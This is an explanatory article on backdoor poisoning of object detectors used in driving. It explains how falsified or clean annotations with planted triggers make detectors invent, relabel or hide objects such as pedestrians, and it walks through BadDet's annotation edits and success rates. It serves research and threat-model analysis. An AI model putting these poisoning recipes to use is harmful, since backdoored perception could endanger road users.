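# Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning of object detectors

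## How object detectors learn from annotated scenes

An object detector is a model that finds and names the objects in an image. It learns from images that people have annotated, and an attacker can poison this training data in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker falsifies some annotations, for instance by deleting the entry for a pedestrian who is visible in the image. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the images, or the scenes in front of the camera, and every annotation remains correct.

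Correct annotations could mislead a detector, though less obviously than false ones, and much of the effect comes from what the detector learns from the parts of an image that nobody annotated.

### One street scene and its annotation

Take a photograph from a car's front camera, 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. It shows a parked car, a pedestrian and a stop sign. An annotator draws a tight rectangle, the bounding box, around each object and gives it a class. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, write each entry as a class followed by two corners of the box, and in that format the annotation looks like this (coordinates count pixels from the top-left corner of the image, across and then down):

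| Class | Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner |
|---|---|---|
| car | (400, 380) | (600, 480) |
| pedestrian | (720, 340) | (770, 490) |
| stop sign | (900, 200) | (950, 250) |

The annotation contains nothing else. The road, the sky and the shopfronts are background, the term for any region that no annotated box covers.

Self-driving cars often carry a LiDAR sensor as well, which measures distance with laser pulses. It records the same street as a point cloud, a list of points that each have three spatial coordinates and a reflection intensity. The annotation still lists classes and boxes, but the boxes are now three-dimensional. The parked car's entry might give its class as car, its centre as 15 metres ahead, 3 metres to the left and 0.75 metres above the road, its size as 4.2 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, and its direction as straight ahead. Whether something counts as an object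 or as background partly depends on the annotation scheme. KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has no class for signs, so the stop sign gets no box and its points count as background.

LiDAR detectors differ mainly in how they process the points. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, distinguish designs that work on raw points from designs that first sort the points into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars). PointPillars, a standard model, turns the columns into an image-like grid and then runs an ordinary image network over it, so a good deal of what holds for camera detectors also applies to it.

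### From candidate boxes to detections

Many detectors start with a large set of candidate boxes and learn which to keep. Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, built a detector of this kind that poisoning studies still test. A small network slides over roughly 2,400 positions in the image and examines nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each one, for a total of about 21,600 candidates. For every anchor, it outputs a correction to the anchor's position and size and an objectness score, the estimated probability that the anchor holds an object of any class. The best-scoring candidates become proposals. A second network then assigns each proposal a class or rejects it as background.

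During training every anchor needs a target, and the annotation supplies it through a measure called intersection over union (IoU): the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Ren and colleagues mark an anchor as positive if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor fits that box better. They mark it as negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3, and they ignore the anchors in between. Training then minimises

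$$L = \frac{1}{N_{cls}}\sum_i L_{cls}(p_i, p_i^*) + \frac{\lambda}{N_{reg}}\sum_i p_i^*\, L_{reg}(t_i, t_i^*)$$

where $p_i$ is the objectness score of anchor $i$, $p_i^*$ is its target (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and $t_i$ and $t_i^*$ are the predicted and correct box adjustments. The remaining symbols only balance the two terms. Since $p_i^*$ multiplies the second term, a negative anchor carries no lesson about where a box should go. Its only lesson is that the score should have been zero.

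In the street scene, an anchor over bare road overlaps none of the three boxes, so its target is 0. An anchor that fits closely around the pedestrian has a target of 1. If someone deletes the pedestrian's entry, that anchor's target becomes 0, even though the pixels are unchanged.

Other detector designs also use the annotated boxes to determine which predictions learn to report an object. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) dropped the separate proposal step. Its detector, YOLO, divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, a confidence score for each box, and a set of class probabilities. The target for the confidence score is the IoU with the real object if the cell is responsible for one, and zero if the cell is empty. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which outputs a fixed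 number of predictions, pairs each annotated object with exactly one of them, and trains the rest towards a special "no object" class. The matching rules have kept changing since. In YOLO26, a current model family described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the part of the network that runs by default after training learns from one matched prediction per annotated object, and an auxiliary part learns from up to ten.

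### What a detector learns from empty regions

Detectors train mostly on background. Redmon and colleagues found that empty grid cells often overpowered the signal from cells with objects in them, which could make training diverge. They therefore halved the weight of the empty boxes.

This works well as long as the unannotated regions really are empty. Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, tested what happens when they are not by discarding annotations from two standard image collections, Pascal VOC and COCO. One version of the data kept every image but removed some boxes from each. The other removed whole images along with their boxes, so that both versions had the same number of boxes left. The detector trained on fewer but fully annotated images was more accurate. If missing boxes only reduced the number of examples to learn from, the version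 with more images should have done at least as well. More likely, the missing boxes trained the detector to treat the unmarked objects as background.

Missing annotations may not harm every part of the detector equally. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018) points out that the proposal network in a detector like Faster R-CNN draws a small random sample from a huge pool of negative anchors, and the sample will seldom include one that sits squarely on an unannotated object. The classifying network is more exposed because it trains on the proposals, which are selected because they look like objects. An unannotated pedestrian is therefore quite likely to be among them, with "background" as the target.

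Annotated scenes teach a detector to report nothing where there is no box. A dirty-label attacker can exploit this by deleting boxes. A clean-label attacker can place a pattern on empty ground, where the correct annotation has no box.

Even without an attacker, ordinary datasets contain plenty of false background, where objects were left unannotated. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate four popular datasets and sorted the errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong classes. The number of annotated objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487 on COCO's validation images and from 39,597 to 63,348 on KITTI. Part of the KITTI increase comes from regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". Wrong classes were rare, at 0.1% to 2.6% of the original annotations. Many of the missing objects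 were small. Among confidently identified objects at least 40 pixels tall, misaligned boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets.

### Measuring accuracy and attack success

Evaluators also use IoU to judge whether a trained detector's output is correct. The car in the street scene has a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high. Suppose the detector reports a box of the same size, 40 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 160 × 100 = 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and as a miss at 0.7.

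The standard summary score is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose the test images contain two stop signs and the detector reports three, of which the most and least confident reports are correct and the middle one is false. After the first report, precision (the share of reports that are right) is 1 and recall (the share of real signs found) is 0.5. After the third, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. Average precision is the area under the smoothed precision-recall curve, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. If cars score 0.90 and pedestrians 0.67, the mAP over the three classes is 0.80.

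The IoU threshold matters a lot when comparing studies. Studies using COCO usually average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) does. Chan and colleagues use only 0.5, which is more lenient. This is probably one reason their poisoned YOLOv3 detectors score around 54% on clean COCO images, compared with about 44% for those in *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023).

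In poisoning studies, mAP on clean images shows whether the detector still works normally. Researchers measure the attack separately by the attack success rate, the share of trigger tests that end as the attacker intended. A trigger is the pattern or object that sets off the planted behaviour. The rate depends on which tests are counted. Suppose an experimenter puts triggers on 200 pedestrians and the detector misses 160 of them, including 40 it would have missed without the triggers. Counting all 200 gives a rate of 80%. Cheng and colleagues put triggers only on objects that the same detector had found correctly without them, which in this example would give 120 out of 160, or 75%. As a control, they also ran triggered images through clean detectors, which lost between 1.6% and 6.6% of the objects.

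Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that a drop in mAP is poor evidence that objects have disappeared, since duplicate or badly placed boxes lower it too. They also note that a detector can report the same pedestrian twice, once as a car and once as a pedestrian, which an ordinary success rate counts as a successful attack. They therefore add a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their original class.

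### Backdoors and the four attack goals

Poisoning happens before or during training, whereas test-time attacks leave the training data unchanged and alter the inputs to a trained model, typically through small changes to the pixels.

Some poisoning only makes a detector worse. Yang and colleagues' random deletions did this without a trigger, and a saboteur could do the same on purpose. A detector with a backdoor, by contrast, behaves normally until the trigger appears, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, so good results on clean test images are no evidence against a backdoor. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to poison the training data and later get the trigger in front of the sensor.

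Chan and colleagues defined four goals for a backdoor in a detector. The table applies them to the street scene, with "car" as the attacker's chosen class in the two misclassification attacks. The last column follows the success measures in *Object Detection Poisoning*, from the documentation of Armory, a software package for testing such attacks.

| Goal | Where the trigger is | What the detector reports | What counts as success |
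|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | on the empty road | the three real objects, plus a pedestrian who is not there | a false box at the trigger |
| Regional misclassification | on the pedestrian | two cars and a stop sign | a triggered object with the attacker's class |
| Global misclassification | once, in a corner of the image | three cars | any object of another class that comes out as the attacker's class |
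| Object disappearance | on the pedestrian | a car and a stop sign | a triggered object with no matching box |

Terminology varies somewhat between papers. *ODPure* (2026) has a single misclassification category, in which the box stays accurate and only the class is wrong. In Chan and colleagues' version, disappearance affects one chosen class, whereas Cheng and colleagues aim to make any object vanish. Dunnett and colleagues treat disappearance as a special case of misclassification. Most detectors have an explicit background class or discard boxes whose class scores are all low, so making a pedestrian vanish amounts to misclassifying the pedestrian as background.

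### From BadNets to clean annotations

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg introduced backdoor poisoning in *BadNets* (2017), and one of their case studies used an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on 8,612 traffic images with boxes around stop, speed-limit and warning signs. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on defences, describes a version of the attack in which a Post-it note on a sign changes the class that the network assigns. It reports a success rate of 99.2%, with 85% accuracy on clean signs. The attack still targeted only the class, like an attack on an image classifier, which gives a whole image one label.

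BadNets relied on false labels. In 2019 Turner, Tsipras and Madry, and separately Barni, Kallas and Tondi in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a classifier while leaving the labels correct. Attacks on detectors followed the same sequence a few years later. *BadDet* set out the four goals in 2022 and pursued all of them by changing annotations. That September, Hua Ma and colleagues described MACAB, which poisons a detector through images with correct annotations. Cheng and colleagues present their 2023 attack as the first clean-label backdoor on detectors, but MACAB is dated earlier. Clean-label attacks came later still for LiDAR, where nearly all the earlier attacks that Parsons and Li list depend on false annotations.

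### Many objects, one annotation

Each image used to train a classifier has one label, so it is simple to say whether the labelling is correct. Images in the detection dataset COCO contain seven annotated objects on average and as many as 63, according to Carion and colleagues. An attacker can change one object's class, move one box, delete an annotation or add a false one, and leave the rest accurate. Chan and colleagues say that backdoors are harder to plant in detectors than in classifiers, partly because a detector has to learn which of several objects a trigger applies to. Many existing defences assume a single label per input, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that this assumption does not transfer to detection.

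The annotation also treats anything it doesn't list as background. If an attacker pastes a second pedestrian into the street image without changing the annotation file, all three entries are still correct, but the annotation is now wrong because it marks a visible person as background. Cheng and colleagues' definition of a clean-label attack excludes this case because it requires both that the annotation files stay unchanged and that the number of objects visible in the image match the number in the file.

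The poisoning rate depends on whether one counts images or objects. If each image contains seven objects and an attacker alters one object in 5% of the images, the attacker has poisoned 5% of the images but only about 0.7% of the objects.

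## What the attacker must control

A detector's training set consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image or a point cloud and $y_i$ is its annotation. An attacker poisons the set by replacing a small share of the pairs with altered pairs $(x_i', y_i')$, and the victim then trains on the whole set as usual. Abbasi and colleagues use this notation to define a clean-label attack as one where $y_i' = y_i$ and a dirty-label attack as one where $y_i' \neq y_i$.

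That is enough for a classifier. For a detector, the definitions must also account for whether the annotations are true, because an unchanged annotation can become false, as with the pasted pedestrian. An attack is dirty-label if some $y_i'$ is false for its $x_i'$. It is clean-label if every $y_i'$ equals $y_i$ and is still true of the altered image or scene. Label-only poisoning is the special case of dirty-label poisoning in which $x_i' = x_i$.

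Cheng and colleagues require the object counts in the image and the file to match. This is easier to check than whether the labels are correct, but it is a slightly weaker condition. If an attacker repaints the stop sign in the street scene as a speed-limit sign, the image still shows three objects and the file still lists three, but one entry now has the wrong class. Cheng and colleagues' own attacks don't use this loophole, since they only add trigger patterns and leave the objects where they were.

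### Two attackers who publish a dataset

The standard dirty-label threat model for detectors comes from Chan and colleagues. Their attacker takes a clean dataset, changes a small portion of the images and their annotations, and publishes the result online. A user downloads it and trains a detector on it. The attacker has no access to the training process.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a certain share of the training images but knows nothing else about how the victim will train. The victim receives the full training set, with the altered images mixed in with the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues consider this the minimum an attacker needs to plant a backdoor through data.

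In both situations, the victim gets images and annotation files together from an untrusted source, and whoever prepared the dataset could have edited the annotations as easily as the images. Cheng and colleagues leave the annotations unchanged for stealth. They argue that a human inspector would easily notice an image that shows more objects than its file lists. "Clean-label" can therefore describe an attacker who can't edit the annotations or one who can but chooses not to. Papers rarely specify which they mean, though the difference matters a good deal when judging how realistic an attack is.

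An attacker who leaves the annotations unchanged still has to know where the objects are. To make objects disappear, Cheng and colleagues scatter triggers over the background and check every position against the annotated boxes. To generate false objects, they put triggers on real objects of the class they want the detector to report. Reading the annotation files is the convenient way to locate objects, but an attacker could also do it more slowly by looking at the images.

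### Four capabilities

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities that an attacker might have, including control over training data, the model and the source code. One of the six, "label limit", is a restriction, meaning that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the samples they poison.

Attacks on detectors can be compared mainly by which of four capabilities the attacker has: changing the images or scenes, changing the annotations, learning something about the victim's model or how it prepares its inputs, and controlling the training itself.

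| Attack | Writes to images or scenes | Writes to annotations | Knows the model or preprocessing | Controls training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | usually | yes | not needed | no |
| Clean-label | yes | no | depends on the method | no |
| Label-only | no | yes | not needed for simple label changes | no |
| Training-control | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A label-only attacker who wants to plant a backdoor must also be able to read the images to find a trigger. The attacker does not change the images, so the trigger must be something that already occurs in them.

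The last row describes attackers such as the one in BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues change the quantity that training minimises to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{det} + \lambda\,\mathcal{P}_{atk}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{det}$ is the detector's normal loss, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack, and $\mathcal{P}_{atk}$ grows whenever a predicted box overlaps an object carrying the trigger and still assigns it its true class with confidence. Someone who only supplies data cannot add such a term, because the victim runs the training code. Dunnett and colleagues say openly that they assume a stronger attacker than earlier work on detectors did.

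All four attackers also need to get the trigger in front of the sensor once the detector is in use. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data. Even when the poisoning has worked, the attack can fail at this later step. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) trained DETR detectors on images with a trigger in the top-left corner, then moved the trigger to 144 positions across the test images. Averaged over all positions, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time. An attacker who cannot control where the trigger will appear in the frame has to prepare for this while poisoning. *DETOUR* does so by varying the trigger's position, size and viewing angle in the training images.

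### Does a clean-label attacker need to know more?

A dirty-label attacker writes the desired wrong answer into the annotation, and ordinary training teaches the detector to give that answer when the trigger is present. A clean-label attacker leaves the annotations correct, so they must link the trigger to the planted behaviour in some other way. One would expect this to require knowledge of the victim's model, or at least some computation.

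*TransCAB* (2022), which describes a clean-label attack on detectors, reviews an older technique from image classification called feature collision. The attacker alters an image so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a quite different image. This requires the attacker to know the feature extractor (the part of the network that computes the representation) and the victim not to change it much afterwards. The technique can therefore work against a victim who fine-tunes a known model, but it fails against one who trains from scratch.

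Parsons and Li cite BadMDA, an attack on LiDAR detectors that leaves the annotations intact but requires access to the victim's architecture and internal representations. The attacker is a vehicle in a network whose members share perception data, a position few outsiders could get into.

TransCAB's own attacker needs to know less, namely the size to which the victim will shrink the images and the function used to shrink them. The paper argues that both are easy to guess, since most users keep their software's defaults and the common options are few and public.

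Cheng and colleagues show that a clean-label attack can work without any of this. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and doesn't run any optimisation. The attack relies on how detectors in general learn to tell objects from background, which is public knowledge.

Parsons and Li's MIRAGE attack falls somewhere in between. The attacker never sees the victim's model, but trains a substitute detector, optimises a cluster of LiDAR points against it, and relies on the result carrying over to the victim. Parsons and Li say that this requires only examples of the target class, here cars, which are widely available in public driving datasets. Their experiment gave the attacker more than that. They fine-tuned the substitute on cars from KITTI and optimised the trigger on 600 KITTI frames, which included the 16 frames they then poisoned. In their scenario, these frames stand for scenes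 that the victim's vehicles recorded. An attacker who only leaves an object by the roadside would not have those recordings, and would have to hope that other driving data is similar enough.

The attacker may not need the substitute model either. A random ball of points the same size as the optimised cluster, which needs no model, made the main test detector classify 42% of the tested pedestrians and cyclists as cars, compared with 73% for the optimised cluster.

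Clean-label poisoning never requires write access to the annotations, and only some versions of it require extra knowledge. However, the attacker may need access to more images. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples to be effective, though that judgement is based mainly on classifiers and may not hold for detectors.

### Who can touch which files

An attacker gains these capabilities from a position in the data supply chain. TransCAB lists contractors who annotate data, volunteers who contribute images, websites from which dataset builders collect pictures, and insiders. Parsons and Li add an attacker who places an object where data-collection vehicles will record it, without touching any files. Both Liu et al. and Dunnett et al. point to companies that train models for others and to pretrained models from the internet.

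The table sets out what each of these can normally change. Some entries depend on how a particular project handles its files.

| Position | Images or scenes | Annotations | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a public dataset | can change | can change | no access |
| Annotation contractor | can change only if the client takes the images back from the contractor | can change | no access |
| Volunteer contributor | can change own uploads | can change only if contributors annotate their uploads | no access |
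| Third-party image host | can change until the user downloads | no access | no access |
| Insider | depends on the job | depends on the job | depends on the job |
| Person who places an object on a collection route | can change the scene, not the recording | no access | no access |
| Outside training provider | can change its copy | can change its copy | full control |
| Supplier of pretrained weights | can change the data behind the weights | can change the data behind the weights | controls the original training, not the user's fine-tuning |

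An annotation contractor is the natural dirty-label attacker. TransCAB gives the example of FLIC, an image dataset whose makers outsourced annotation to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Curators then checked the images by hand and rejected some, such as those where a person was partly hidden. If a client keeps the original images and accepts only annotation files, the contractor can carry out only a label-only attack. A contractor who returns both images and annotations can carry out any kind of data poisoning.

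Image hosts are in the opposite position. Some web-scale datasets are lists of addresses from which each user downloads the images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have controlled 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, or around 40,000 images, by buying expired domains that it pointed to. That is a smaller share of the training data than was poisoned by TransCAB (0.14%), Parsons and Li (0.5%), or Cheng and colleagues (5%). LAION also has captions rather than bounding boxes. In a detection dataset built the same way, the new owner of a domain would have to supply images that fit the existing boxes for the attack to remain clean-label.

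Timing also matters. ImageNet's builders collected images from the web, then had crowdworkers annotate them, and many detectors use the dataset for pretraining. An attacker who planted an image before the collection could leave the labeling to honest annotators, who would presumably label it correctly.

An attacker who places an object on a collection route also acts before anyone has annotated the scene, so there is no file to tamper with. But they can't be sure how many frames will contain the object, so they can't set the poisoning rate. They also don't know how the annotator will treat it. If the object sits on a parked car, the annotator might stretch the car's box to include it or might leave it out. Parsons and Li avoid these uncertainties in their experiment by adding points directly to existing recordings, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the attack is practical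 with a physical object.

### Which attacker is realistic?

Parsons and Li argue that dirty-label attacks on driving data are implausible. They say that projects using crowdsourced or third-party annotations put them through review stages designed to catch any that don't fit the scene, and that companies annotating data they collected themselves tightly control the process, so an outsider has no natural way to tamper with it. They conclude that a realistic attacker can change only the scenes in both cases.

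The argument about review seems stronger against misclassification attacks than against disappearance attacks. Penquitt and colleagues' re-annotation showed that missing boxes are common in popular datasets and wrong classes are rare. A reviewer could easily mistake a deleted pedestrian box for one more omission, whereas an attacker who relabels pedestrians as cars runs a greater risk of detection.

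In-house annotation keeps outsiders away from the annotation files, but it does little to stop an employee with legitimate access. There is also some tension in Parsons and Li's threat model, which lets the attacker insert poisoned samples by compromising data collection or the distribution of third-party datasets. An attacker who has compromised distribution can often reach the annotation files too, which puts them in much the same position as Chan and colleagues' attacker.

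TransCAB disagrees with Parsons and Li about who could access the annotations. It starts from the opposite observation, that outsourcing annotation is common, and treats the contractor as a serious threat. But it agrees with them about review. It assumes that the victim may check every image against its annotation, so its attacker keeps the annotations correct.

NIST calls clean-label poisoning a realistic threat model when the attacker doesn't control the labelling. In its malware-detection example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other external process decides on the label. A driving company that records public streets and annotates the recordings itself is in a similar situation, because anyone can alter the street but only the company's annotators can draw the bounding boxes. The comparison doesn't apply to a company that downloads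 a finished dataset.

Dunnett and colleagues call it realistic to assume that the attacker controls training, because companies often outsource training, run it on rented cloud machines or start from someone else's pretrained weights. They add that data poisoning alone plants unreliable backdoors in detectors. That may be true, but it only explains why an attacker would want control over training, not how often one could get it. Some papers also use outsourced training to motivate attacks that need much less control. For example, Chan and colleagues mention it in their introduction but then define an attacker with no access to training.

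A survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry gives some idea of how often attackers could have such access (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Only 4.7% reported a system in which outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs after deployment, as a backdoor requires. Access to the inputs is easier to get for a driving system than these figures suggest, because anyone can stand in front of a car's camera.

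Training data that an attacker cannot access may still come from public sources. Among the participants whose finished training set was inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, at least 42% took some of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters from them. Companies thus tended to use either a lot of public data or none. This fits poorly with most of the backdoor research that Grosse and colleagues compared it with, where 20 of 32 papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. The clean-label detector attacks above assume much smaller shares, which makes them more plausible in this respect.

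Nearly half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties. By these figures, using outside models is far more common than open access to training data. This supports Dunnett and colleagues' choice of attacker, but it doesn't show how many of those third parties an attacker could compromise.

The survey can't settle the dispute over dirty-label and clean-label attackers, because its questions covered access to training data as a whole, without separating inputs from labels. It also covered AI in general, and only about 9% of the participants' companies were carmakers or their suppliers. For driving, *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, by Grosse and Alahi (2024), calls for more realistic security evaluations and lists training-time attacks among the areas that need more research.

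*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, about half of whom worked with structured labels such as bounding boxes, and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Two answers described poisoning, one of them only vaguely. The other said that employees of a partner company, whose task was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and would "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort", which harmed the models. This is a single anonymous report, and it mentions neither a detector nor a backdoor, but it describes people who had the kind of access that Parsons and Li consider implausible and a motive to misuse it.

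In NIST's accounts of poisoning incidents, the attackers worked through the inputs and did not break into a store of labels. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, someone uploaded many slightly different samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, unlike a detector trained once on a fixed dataset.

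Neither NIST's list nor the two surveys contain a confirmed case of poisoning a real object detector. The attacks on detectors described here are researchers' experiments. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over the training process, which may well be the main reason for the lack of cases. But a backdoor leaves a detector's accuracy on clean images largely intact, so a victim might have nothing to report until the attacker uses the trigger.

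## How dirty-label poisoning changes the annotations

Chan and colleagues pursued the four backdoor goals by adding, deleting and reclassifying annotation entries. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) made objects disappear another way, by keeping the entry but shrinking its box to zero size.

### Five edits to the street scene

The table shows each edit applied to the street scene. The attacker's chosen class is "car" for the two misclassification attacks and "pedestrian" for the others. The attacker also adds a trigger to the image. It goes on the empty road for generation, in a corner for global misclassification, and on the pedestrian for the other three attacks.

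| Correct entry | Generation | Regional misclassification | Global misclassification | Disappearance | Zero-size box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, (400, 380), (600, 480) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| pedestrian, (720, 340), (770, 490) | unchanged | car, same box | car, same box | deleted | pedestrian, (745, 415), (745, 415) |
| stop sign, (900, 200), (950, 250) | unchanged | unchanged | car, same box | unchanged | unchanged |
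| no entry | pedestrian, (275, 525), (325, 675) | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry |

Chan and colleagues write a correct annotation as $y = [o_1, \dots, o_n]$, with one entry $o_i$ per object. Each entry lists the object's class $c_i$, then its box's top-left corner $(a_{i,1}, b_{i,1})$ and bottom-right corner $(a_{i,2}, b_{i,2})$. In the street scene, the pedestrian's entry is $o_2 = [\text{pedestrian}, 720, 340, 770, 490]$. On a poisoned image, the attacker replaces $y$ with a false annotation $y_{target}$. The attacker's chosen class is $t$.

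For object generation, the true entries stay and the attacker appends a false one:

$$y_{target} = [o_1, \dots, o_n, o_{target}]$$

$$o_{target} = \left[t,\; a + \tfrac{W_t}{2} - \tfrac{W_b}{2},\; b + \tfrac{H_t}{2} - \tfrac{H_b}{2},\; a + \tfrac{W_t}{2} + \tfrac{W_b}{2},\; b + \tfrac{H_t}{2} + \tfrac{H_b}{2}\right]$$

Here $(a, b)$ is the trigger's top-left corner, $W_t \times H_t$ is the trigger's size, and $W_b \times H_b$ is the size of the false box. The arithmetic centres the false box on the trigger. In the table, the trigger's centre is at (300, 600), and the false pedestrian is as large as the real one.

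Both misclassification attacks keep every box and replace the class:

$$y_{target} = [o_1, \dots, o_n] \text{ with } c_i = t \text{ for every } i$$

The regional attack also changes every class, because Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every object that doesn't already belong to the chosen class. In the street scene, the pedestrian and the stop sign would each carry a trigger and the file would list three cars, as in the global attack. The two attacks would then differ only in the image, which has a trigger on each relabelled object in the regional attack and a single trigger for the whole scene in the global attack. The Armory version of the regional attack can also relabel a single source class, such as pedestrians, which gives the annotation in the table.

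For disappearance, $t$ is the class that should vanish, and the attacker keeps only the entries of other classes:

$$y_{target} = \{o_i \in y \mid c_i \neq t\}$$

If a second pedestrian were standing in the street, both would get triggers and both entries would go.

Luo and colleagues describe a box by its centre, width, height and class, and their attack sets the width and height to zero, changing $[\hat{x}, \hat{y}, w, h, c]$ to $[\hat{x}, \hat{y}, 0, 0, c]$. The pedestrian's entry goes from $[745, 415, 50, 150, \text{pedestrian}]$ to $[745, 415, 0, 0, \text{pedestrian}]$, which keeps the correct class and centre. A box with no area has an IoU of zero with every anchor, so no anchor over the pedestrian can reach the 0.7 threshold with this box. The effect should be much the same as deleting the entry, and Luo and colleagues describe their attack as removing boxes. They call it untargeted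 because they pick objects at random from any class, whereas BadDet's disappearance attack is limited to one class.

### Classes, boxes and other metadata

Most of these edits leave much of the annotation intact. Misclassification changes classes but not coordinates or the number of entries. Generation and disappearance change the number of entries but leave the other entries accurate. The zero-size edit changes only a box's dimensions, so the number of entries is still correct.

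Driving datasets store more than boxes and class labels. KITTI's annotations also record how much of each object is hidden behind something else or cut off by the edge of the image. Separate files hold the calibration, which gives the relative positions of the cameras and the LiDAR sensor, and the raw recordings have timestamps. BadDet's notation includes none of these, and the LiDAR attacks below also work by altering the boxes. Deleting an entry removes its occlusion flag too, but there appears to be no published backdoor attack on a detector that works by falsifying occlusion flags, timestamps or calibration.

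Detectors usually don't learn to predict occlusion flags, so a false flag would have little direct effect on the training loss. Calibration could matter more, because KITTI gives its three-dimensional boxes in the camera's coordinates and the training software needs the calibration to place them among the LiDAR points. A wrong calibration would misplace boxes even if their entries are correct. But it would misplace all the boxes in a frame together, so it is poorly suited to an attacker who wants to affect one object.

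### Why false annotations work

A detector trained on poisoned data minimises its usual loss. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, an attack on detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data, write out the general form of this training problem:

$$\min \sum_{(x', y') \in \mathcal{D}_{back}} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y') + \sum_{(x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{clean}} \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)$$

The first sum covers the poisoned images $x'$ with their false annotations $y'$, and the second covers the clean data. Both use the same loss $\mathcal{L}$. The victim sees the poisoned and clean data as a single dataset.

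Suppose the pedestrian carries a trigger and is annotated as a car. Early in training, the classifying network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.90 and "car" 0.05. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotated class. With the correct annotation, the loss would be $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$. With the false one, it is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.00$. The correct prediction therefore produces a large loss, which training reduces by raising the probability of "car".

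Training on the clean images has the opposite effect, because pedestrians without triggers are still labelled correctly. A detector can fit both sets of annotations only by using the trigger or memorising individual images. If it uses the trigger, it predicts "car" for a pedestrian when the pattern is present and "pedestrian" when it is absent. If it gives "car" a probability of 0.90 on the triggered pedestrian, the loss there falls to 0.11, and the loss on the clean images doesn't increase.

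A disappearance attack works through the objectness score. Once the target for an anchor around the pedestrian is 0, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, while a score of 0.1 gives only 0.11. In a generation attack, the anchors that fit the false box have a target of 1, and the box-position part of the loss also applies to them. The detector therefore learns both to draw a box around the trigger and how large to make it.

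The attack does not depend on the trigger resembling anything because, as Parsons and Li note, the forged annotation itself links the trigger to the target class.

### BadDet's experiments

Chan and colleagues tested their attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with "person" as the chosen class throughout. They trained on Pascal VOC and COCO and followed each detector's normal training procedure. The poisoning rate, counted in images, was 10% for generation, 30% for both kinds of misclassification and 20% for disappearance. These are the attack success rates:

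| Detector and dataset | Generation | Regional misclassification | Global misclassification | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 98.1% | 88.2% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 95.4% | 62.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 98.3% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 55.3% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 95.8% | 59.4% | 48.5% | 57.4% |

The VOC figures for disappearance come from a larger version of the dataset than the other three, so comparisons along those rows are approximate.

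The misclassification attacks give a new class to every object that isn't a person in the poisoned images, so a poisoning rate of 30% could falsify up to about 30% of the class labels for such objects. Chan and colleagues nevertheless report that performance on clean images fell by less than 10%. It fell more under the attacks that falsify more annotations. YOLOv3 trained on VOC had a clean mAP of 78.7% after the generation attack, 74.8% after regional misclassification and 73.2% after global misclassification.

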